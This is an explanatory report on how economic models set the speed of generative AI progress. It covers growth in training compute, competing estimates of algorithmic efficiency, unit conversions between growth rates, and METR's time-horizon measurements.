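# How fast does generative AI improve? The speed parameters used in economic models and how they are justified

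## What is a speed-of-change parameter?

A speed-of-change parameter, or speed parameter, is any number in an economic model that sets how fast a technology, or people's use of it, changes. Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. In models of generative AI, a speed parameter may be the yearly growth of the computing power that developers use, the number of months it takes for the cost of a given level of performance to halve, or the share of office work that AI can do by 2030. Economists use speed parameters in models of growth, wages and employment, and in smaller models of single markets for AI-made goods.

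These models' forecasts differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute (part of the AI company Anthropic), describes published estimates of AI's effect on productivity as spanning orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the paper's own model, the same equations put gross domestic product in 2030 anywhere from 1.6 to 32 percent above its path without AI, depending on how quickly AI and its use advance and how much work AI takes from people.

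### Why a model needs a rate

Nobody can run a national economy twice, once with AI and once without. In *The Computational Experiment*, Kydland and Prescott (1994) gave this difficulty as the reason to build a model economy. A model economy is a system of equations for what households want and what firms can produce, which a computer uses to work out what everyone would do. They wrote that such a model is meant to answer a well-posed quantitative question, and that critics can judge it only against that question, because every model leaves things out and is in that sense false.

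Questions about AI are usually about a particular time. To estimate what today's chatbots would do to wages if every firm had them, an economist needs to know how much time the chatbots save. Estimating how much higher output will be in 2030 also requires knowing what AI will be able to do and how many firms will use it by then. The theory of households and firms doesn't contain that information, so the economist has to add a rate of AI progress or a theory of what drives it.

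### The task-based model

Korinek and colleagues start from a task-based model, as does Acemoglu (2025) in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Output in such a model comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. AI lowers the cost of some tasks, either by helping workers finish sooner or by doing the whole task. Tasks do not easily replace one another. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5, so when one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use only 0.5 percent more of it relative to the other.

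For small changes, the effect on the whole economy reduces to a product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected share × diffusion share × gain per task

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to wages, about 60 percent in the United States. The affected share is the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, on which AI can be useful. The diffusion share is the fraction of the work on those tasks that people or firms do with AI. The gain per task is the fall in the logarithm of unit cost when people or firms do the work with AI.

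The formula rests on Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving times the activity's share of total spending. Adding up these gains over all affected tasks gives the product above. The formula includes the labour share because the affected share counts only tasks that people did before AI, and those tasks account for 60 percent of spending.

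Korinek and colleagues give an example using the values they assume for the start of 2030 in the middle of their three scenarios. AI can help with 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of the work on those tasks, and where they use it, the logarithm of cost falls by 0.45. The gain is then 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The exact solution of their equations is 0.029, so the formula slightly overestimates the gain, which is why they use exact solutions in their simulations. The formula is the same whether AI replaces or assists the worker, because the cost falls by the same amount either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for who receives the gain.

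The formula contains no rate of change. It gives a level of productivity, which at the start of 2030 is 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, not a growth rate that is 3 percent higher each year. Economists add speed by letting the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task change over time. Because the three are multiplied, a low value for any one of them keeps the total gain small. If firms used AI on 4 percent of the affected work instead of 40 percent, the gain in the example would be a tenth as large, however capable the AI.

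### Four kinds of speed

Speed parameters differ in what it is that grows.

| Kind | What changes | How authors usually state it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of inputs | The computing operations that developers spend on AI | Factor or orders of magnitude a year |
| Growth of efficiency | The computing power, or the money, that a fixed level of performance takes | Halving time |
| Growth of capability | Scores on benchmarks (standard tests), or the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate | Points a year, or doubling time |
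| Growth of economic reach | The affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task | Value at a given date |

The best-known efficiency figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months. This is algorithmic progress, in which developers find methods that get the same result with fewer operations.

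Effective compute is the product of inputs and efficiency. It is the main measure of AI progress in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If developers used four times as many operations each year, and each operation achieved 2.8 times as much as the year before, effective compute would grow about elevenfold a year.

Even this simple product assumes that a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that count against this assumption. At the performance a small model reaches with 10^15 training operations, the tested innovations together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9 relative to the LSTM, a network design that preceded today's Transformers. Halving the required compute every 8 months from 2012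 to 2023 would compound to a factor of roughly 90,000. Epoch AI concedes that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how the gains vary with scale.

An economist needs a rule, called a mapping, to convert effective compute or capability into economic reach. For example, if the time horizon doubles from one hour to two, the increase in the affected share depends on how much paid work comes in tasks of one to two hours, and on how often the AI must succeed before a firm will trust it. Neither of these can be inferred from the doubling time alone.

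Shares also cannot exceed 100 percent, while computing power mostly has no ceiling over the period these models cover. Korinek and colleagues put the affected share at 14 percent in mid-2026. If it grew 2.8-fold each year, the pace of algorithmic efficiency, it would pass 100 percent within two years. They therefore let the affected share and the diffusion share follow logistic curves, S-shaped paths that flatten as they near a maximum.

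The mapping can be more uncertain than the rate. In Epoch AI's rule, the training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all tasks, plausibly ranges from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. With effective compute growing by one order of magnitude a year, that range alone moves the date of full automation by eight years.

### Rates from outside the model and rates from within

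Korinek and colleagues set the pace of AI outside their model. They assume curves for the affected share and the diffusion share and a straight line for the gain per task, and nothing that happens in the simulated economy changes these paths. They acknowledge that if AI speeds up research on AI itself, the assumed paths must already include that speedup.

Epoch AI's model generates its growth rates instead. Algorithmic efficiency, S, grows according to the money that the simulated economy spends on software research, R:

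growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

The exponent λ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to spending, meaning the percentage change in the growth rate caused by a one-percent change in spending. Epoch AI sets it at 0.14, so doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only about 10 percent faster. The exponent φ, set at 0.32, measures how much harder new improvements become to find as efficiency rises. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, the same budget yields less than half the original growth rate. Epoch AI also puts a ceiling on efficiency, which slows growth further as the economy approaches it. Economists call growth semi-endogenous when research drives it and new ideas get scarcer as the stock of ideas grows.

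When a model calculates its own growth rate, the modeller must still choose values for θ, φ and λ, and these are harder for a reader to check than an assumed growth rate. A reader can compare the claim that AI algorithms will keep doubling in efficiency every year with the historical record, but few readers will have a view on whether λ should be 0.14 or 0.4.

### Estimated, calibrated or assumed

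Some speed parameters are estimates, meaning that they are inferred from data by a statistical method and have a margin of error. One example is the halving time that Ho and colleagues report, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

Calibration means setting a model's parameters from outside evidence or judgement. Kydland and Prescott compare it to marking a thermometer. The maker marks 0 at the mercury's level in icy water and 100 at its level in boiling water, and relies on the theory that mercury expands evenly in between. Similarly, an economist adjusts a model until it gives the right answer to a question with a known answer, and only then uses it to answer a new one. Epoch AI calibrates θ this way, choosing the value that makes simulated algorithmic efficiency grow at an initial rate of 70 percent a year in 2025. Wang (2024), in lecture slides on quantitative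 macroeconomics, presents calibration and estimation as complements.

Calibration is only as good as the evidence an economist can take from other studies. Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, doubted that a ready supply of suitable estimates exists, and asked economists to routinely report how uncertain their parameters are and how much the results depend on them. Suitable estimates are indeed scarce for AI. Epoch AI's λ traces back to a study of the chess program Stockfish, because Stockfish provided by far the best data on the returns to software research.

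A scenario assumption is a weaker kind of claim, in which the economist picks a value to define a case and works out what would follow. Korinek and colleagues base their 2026 values for the affected share and the diffusion share on measurements of AI use. Their 2030 values are assumptions, and they attach no probabilities to them. A single line on a chart can therefore start with data and end with an assumption, with no visible break between them.

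### Units, and how a rate misleads without one

Authors state growth rates for computing power and algorithms in several units, which can be converted exactly into one another. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. The natural logarithm of that factor is the logarithmic rate, and 100 times that rate is the growth in log points. The base-10 logarithm of the factor is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, which equals the logarithmic rate divided by about 2.303.

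If required compute halves every 8 months, it halves 1.5 times a year, so efficiency multiplies by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, each year. The natural logarithm of 2.83 is 1.04, so the rate is 104 log points a year. Dividing 1.04 by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

| Rate as stated | Factor a year | Log points a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time |
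|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required compute halves every 8 months | 2.8 | 104 | 0.45 | 8 months |
| 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 2.5 | 92 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| 70 percent a year, logarithmic | 2.0 | 70 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 70 percent a year, ordinary growth | 1.7 | 53 | 0.23 | 16 months |

Epoch AI describes algorithmic progress as a halving every 9 to 16 months, as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and as 70 percent a year. The 70 percent figure comes from an equation for continuous growth, so it is a logarithmic rate and means a factor of 2.0 a year, not the 1.7 an ordinary percentage would give. After ten years at a constant pace, the logarithmic reading gives a gain of about 1,100-fold and the ordinary reading about 200-fold. The 8-month halving would give more than 32,000-fold.

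Logarithmic and ordinary percentages are almost equal at typical macroeconomic growth rates, such as 2 percent a year, but they differ widely at AI rates, so readers need to know which one is meant. The 8-month halving of required compute is equivalent to a 65 percent annual fall in compute, a 183 percent annual rise in efficiency, or a logarithmic rate of 104 percent a year. The same applies to the gain per task, where a gain of 0.45 in logarithms is a 57 percent rise in productivity or a 36 percent fall in cost.

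Compounding also widens the margin of error. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the central estimate gives a gain of about 180-fold, and the interval gives gains from about 20-fold to about 4,100-fold.

Omitting a speed parameter's time period is as misleading as omitting its unit. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an early version of Acemoglu's article, warns that the article's headline figure, a TFP gain of 0.71 percent, is a total for ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Growth of 0.71 percent a year would add up to 7.3 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's forecast.

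## How fast do computing power and algorithms improve?

Effective compute grows when developers use more computing operations and when their algorithms get more out of each one. The evidence on operations is fairly good, and most estimates of their growth are near fourfold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers use the term for different measurements.

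### Training compute and the price of hardware

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI can speed up its own development, cites Epoch AI's data showing that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a factor of 4.1 a year. That figure covers the models Epoch AI classes as notable, for example because researchers cite them widely or because they cost over a million dollars to train. Counting only the best model at each date would give a faster growth rate.

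Training compute grows because developers spend more and because hardware's price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, improves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that price-performance has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades and that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Multiplying the two gives 3.75, close to the fourfold growth they cite for the largest training runs.

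Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides the growth in training compute between better chips and higher spending slightly differently. Training compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Under Moore's law, by which chips become twice as efficient every two years, better chips explain only a factor of two. Spending must therefore have grown eightfold, or about 2.8-fold a year. This version of Moore's law means that chips improve 1.4-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in Genewein and colleagues. Over ten years the two rates give 32-fold and 58-fold improvements, a small difference compared with the disagreements about algorithms.

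The fourfold trend is less certain for the last two years. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026) that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Spending on computing has nonetheless kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (entry of 18 November 2026), Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

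Training runs can grow at a different rate from spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training runs of its models and the rest went into experiments. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year and takes the same number of weeks, its share of that capacity rises by about a fifth each year, which cannot go on indefinitely.

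### Running the same task again

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing two training runs that reach the same performance with different methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the compute-equivalent gain, f, such that if the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only C/f.

The most direct way to find f is to choose a task, run old and new models on it, and count operations. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy that AlexNet, an influential 2012 neural network, reached on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations. The required compute had halved about every 16 months, so training became 1.7 times as efficient each year.

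A similar test exists for language models. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Because the test measures time, it also captures gains from programming that keeps the chips busier without reducing the number of operations.

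Tests like these change only the method, but they measure progress at a fixed level of performance that soon becomes easy to reach. Progress in reaching a 2012 accuracy target or a 2019 loss may not match progress on the most capable models.

### Regressing results on compute and date

Retraining large models is expensive, so other researchers have worked from published results. Each result provides a score, a training compute figure and a date. In its simplest form, the statistical model is:

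score = k × ln(compute) + g × years + constant

The coefficient k measures how much the score rises with more compute, and g measures how much it rises each year at the same compute. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(g/k) each year. If ten times the compute adds 1 point and a year adds 0.4 points, one year of better algorithms raises the score as much as 0.4 orders of magnitude more compute.

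Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online forecasting tool, gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. The required computing power halves every 9 months at the central value, and every 5 to 15 months across the interval. The tool uses this estimate as its baseline for AI in general and applies a separate multiplier because progress outside image recognition may be faster or slower.

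*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applied the approach to language models with a more elaborate equation for the loss. Its halving time of 8 months is the figure later authors cite most, but they give different annual rates for it. Korinek gives 2.5-fold a year, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 2.83-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues give threefold. Over ten years, the totals from 2.5-fold and threefold annual growth differ by a factor of six. *On the Origin* also gives the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as 22,000-fold, which an 8-month halving time produces in a little under ten years, not eleven.

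Later models have used both better algorithms and more compute, so regression has few cases with which to separate their effects, and more of the same data will not fix this. The 2024 paper also assumed that software was equally good in every company at a given date. Ho, its first author, calls this assumption clearly false in his Epoch AI essay. He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

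### Fitting a capability score to compute and date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced training loss with a score for general capability. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model, using the method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then described each model with the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is its capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms.

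To separate compute from date, they estimated k within families of models. Meta, for example, trained its LLaMA models in several sizes with the same data and methods, so differences in capability within the family come from compute. Three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The researchers then used this k to calculate b for every model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

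The uncertainty is large because k is in the exponent. The estimate from LLaMA 2 alone (k = 0.20) is a fourfold improvement a year, while the estimate from LLaMA 3.1 alone (k = 0.12) is twentyfold. After also accounting for statistical error, Ho, Denain and colleagues get a range of 1 to 50. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The researchers also estimated k from all models at once, which gave rates of only 2.7 to 3.5 a year. They expect this method to underestimate k because later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

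They made two direct checks that do not depend on the equation. In the first, they took ten narrow bands of capability and, for each, found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by 2-fold to 400-fold a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10-fold. In the second, they compared models with about the same training compute and measured how much capability rose over time. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, which is equivalent to an 11-fold annual saving in compute if k is 0.168. The two results agree with each other and are somewhat higher than the main estimate.

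Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the checks less reliable than the main estimate. They give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used about a fifth as much training compute. A line through those two models would imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, each year. The gap in compute instead reflects how inefficiently xAI had trained Grok 4.

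### Catching up with an earlier model

The highest recent estimate comes from a similar method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. The post uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

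The median slope is 16-fold a year, so required compute halves about every three months. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusts more is about 60-fold a year, with a halving time of two months. He forecasts about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho guessed that progress is around 10-fold a year once all training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and added that his guess might change from day to day. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He still thinks "several times per year" is a reasonable description, because quite different methods all show fast progress.

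| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Factor a year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5 | 1.8–6.0 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score from many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Score from many benchmarks, catch-up only | 16–60 | 2–200, around a forecast of 20 |
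| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | No single measure | 10 | 2–50 |

The estimates in the table are less independent than they look. Ho is the first author of both papers listed under his name and also made the guess. MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and an error in those figures would affect several rows.

### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, a Google language model, with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the original. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, without which DistilBERT could not exist. A catch-up rate is useful for estimating when smaller companies will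 match today's best models, but it does not describe how fast the best models improve.

Distillation cannot explain the whole gap, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, and including them lowered the estimate only slightly, from about 6-fold to about 5-fold a year.

Estimates based on benchmarks also include gains from better data, which are hard to see in training loss. A model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, so researchers cannot easily compare the losses of models trained on different data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. Ho finds it hard to explain rapid progress without these changes. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3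 should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain such a large gain. He thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because developers can train for them. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the method overestimates progress because later models were trained more for benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. Ho thinks the effect is real but modest, since some of the gains also appear on tasks outside the benchmarks.

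Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers use human feedback or automatic rewards to teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. The 2024 language-model estimate covers pre-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as 10 times the pre-training compute. Spread over two years, that gain would raise a rate of 2.8-fold a year to almost 9-fold. The gain may not recur, and it is partly offset because reasoning models use much more compute each time someone runs them. The MIRI post replies to this objection that a better training method is algorithmic progress like any other. That is fair for a model of what AI can do, but a model of what AI costs must also count the extra compute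 that users pay for.

Estimates can also agree closely by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay of February 2026, begins with three figures: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of about fourfold improvement a year, and an estimate of about threefold a year from the prices of open models. All three imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. But Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, while the price-based figure is for the cost of running one.

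### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin* found only small gains at 10^15 operations, then tested what happens as models grow.

They compared three designs: the LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a Transformer without four of the improvements that researchers had made since 2017. They trained each design in a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each one they fitted a curve on which loss, above a floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of compute:

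loss above the floor = a × C^(−β)

Setting the loss of an old and a new design equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − β_old/β_new)

If both designs have the same β, the exponent is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has a larger β, the gain grows with compute.

The two Transformers had nearly the same β, so the later improvements to the Transformer gave a roughly constant gain. Together they gained less than tenfold, and most gained less than twofold each. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the move from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but combining the changes saved only 7.9-fold.

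The LSTM had a smaller β than the Transformer, so its disadvantage grew from 7.9-fold at a lenient loss target to 29-fold at a stricter one that takes more compute to reach. The researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain that also depends on scale. The remaining changes contributed 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

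*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the total algorithmic gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes that depend on scale. This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, who attribute algorithmic progress largely to many small improvements that accumulate. The gain also depends on who is training the model. At 10^16 operations, it was only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

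If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm researchers use for comparison. The paper's example is a series of modern Transformers with a twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers from a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each word. As developers train these models with more compute every year, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The 63 percent growth requires no new inventions and would stop if training compute stopped growing.

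Cunningham and colleagues write that the paper shows "conclusively" that the simple product of compute and algorithmic efficiency is the wrong model. Ho is more cautious because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the main result requires extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. The estimate is sensitive to that extrapolation. An earlier version of the paper, which Ho quotes, gives a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, while the current version gives 3,360-fold at about a tenth of the compute. The paper also warns that better settings for large LSTMs, which few researchers have looked for, could narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when the paper varied the difference in β by 25 percent either way.

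There is strong evidence that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale in the range the researchers tested. The evidence for the size of that advantage at frontier scale is much weaker, and it is of little use for judging progress since 2023, which the paper does not cover. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not settle the matter either, because they had too few frontier models at very different levels of compute. AI improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which suggests to Ho that something other than scale, probably data, also contributed.

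Economists who project what happens when compute growth slows need to know whether algorithmic progress would slow too. *On the Origin* argues that it might, because most past gains needed ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously and illustrate it with an equation in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. Had compute been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

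### Multiplying the factors into effective compute

Most forecasts multiply the rates anyway. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for hardware price-performance, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10-fold a year. Korinek had reached the same 10-fold figure in 2024 by multiplying fourfold growth in training compute by 2.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. He took his rate for algorithms from the 2024 language-model estimate, while Genewein and colleagues took theirs mainly from image recognition. They also cite the sixfold estimate from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and using it would have raised their product to 22.5.

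The choice matters more as the years go by. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows as follows:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 8.4-fold | 0.92 | 42,000-fold |
| 2.8-fold (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 11-fold | 1.05 | 185,000-fold |
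| 6-fold (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 24-fold | 1.38 | 8 million-fold |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess for Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 1.60 | 100 million-fold |

The five-year totals in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 2,400. The table holds compute growth constant, so the whole difference comes from the estimates of algorithmic progress.

Growth rates can be multiplied only if each counts a different source of growth. The easiest mistake is to count hardware twice. The fourfold growth in training compute already includes better chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 for price-performance and 3 for algorithms gives 18-fold growth a year instead of 12-fold. After five years the result is 7.6 times too large. The product can include either the fourfold figure or its two components, 1.5 and 2.5.

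Forecasters can make a similar mistake with post-training. Ho's guess of 10-fold a year already includes gains from reasoning and other post-training methods, so adding a separate allowance for them counts them twice. The 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold excludes these gains, so a forecast based on it alone misses them.

Scale-dependent gains distort a forecast when the growth of training compute changes. As long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the product of the compute and algorithmic factors can match past growth. But if a modeller cuts compute growth to twofold a year, to represent a shortage of chips or electricity, and leaves the algorithmic factor unchanged, the forecast still includes efficiency gains that depended on the faster growth. It therefore understates how much the shortage would slow progress.

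Multiplying compute growth by catch-up rates does not give the growth in effective compute at the frontier, because part of the catch-up rate comes from followers learning from a stronger model, and a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. With fourfold compute growth and MIRI's range of catch-up rates, this calculation would give growth of 64-fold to 240-fold a year.

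## How fast do AI capabilities rise, and how fast do they get cheaper?

Effective compute measures what developers put into AI. An economist also needs to know what the resulting models can do and what they cost to use in order to set the affected share or the gain per task. The two main measures of capability are METR's time horizon, in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in points. Both have risen quickly for years, but neither converts easily into paid work. Economic models can use prices directly because they are in dollars, but published estimates of how fast prices fall range from fivefold to fiftyfold a year.

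### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

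METR starts with a collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR times professionals with about five years of experience on average as they attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where no human attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. An AI model then tries each task six to eight times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail.

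METR fits a curve to these results, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

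Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model completes 70 percent of 3-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. Because the slope is so shallow, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model completed 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, and β stayed the same, its 50 percent horizon would be almost 24 hours.

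METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, which implies a constant growth rate. The line's slope gives the doubling time. According to METR's FAQ on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this exponential trend fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

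### Three windows, three doubling times

METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling about every 7 months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). These periods overlap, and the estimates differ because each trend line starts in a different year.

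A long window averages the slow growth of the early years with the faster growth since, while a short one reflects recent growth more closely but includes fewer models. METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the window that starts in 2023, but no interval for the window that starts in 2024.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching from METR's older task set to its newer one shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time over the longest window hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the three earliest models.

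Most estimates from later in 2026 fall between those for the two shorter windows. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 4 to 4.5 months. All three draw on METR's measurements, so they are not independent confirmations.

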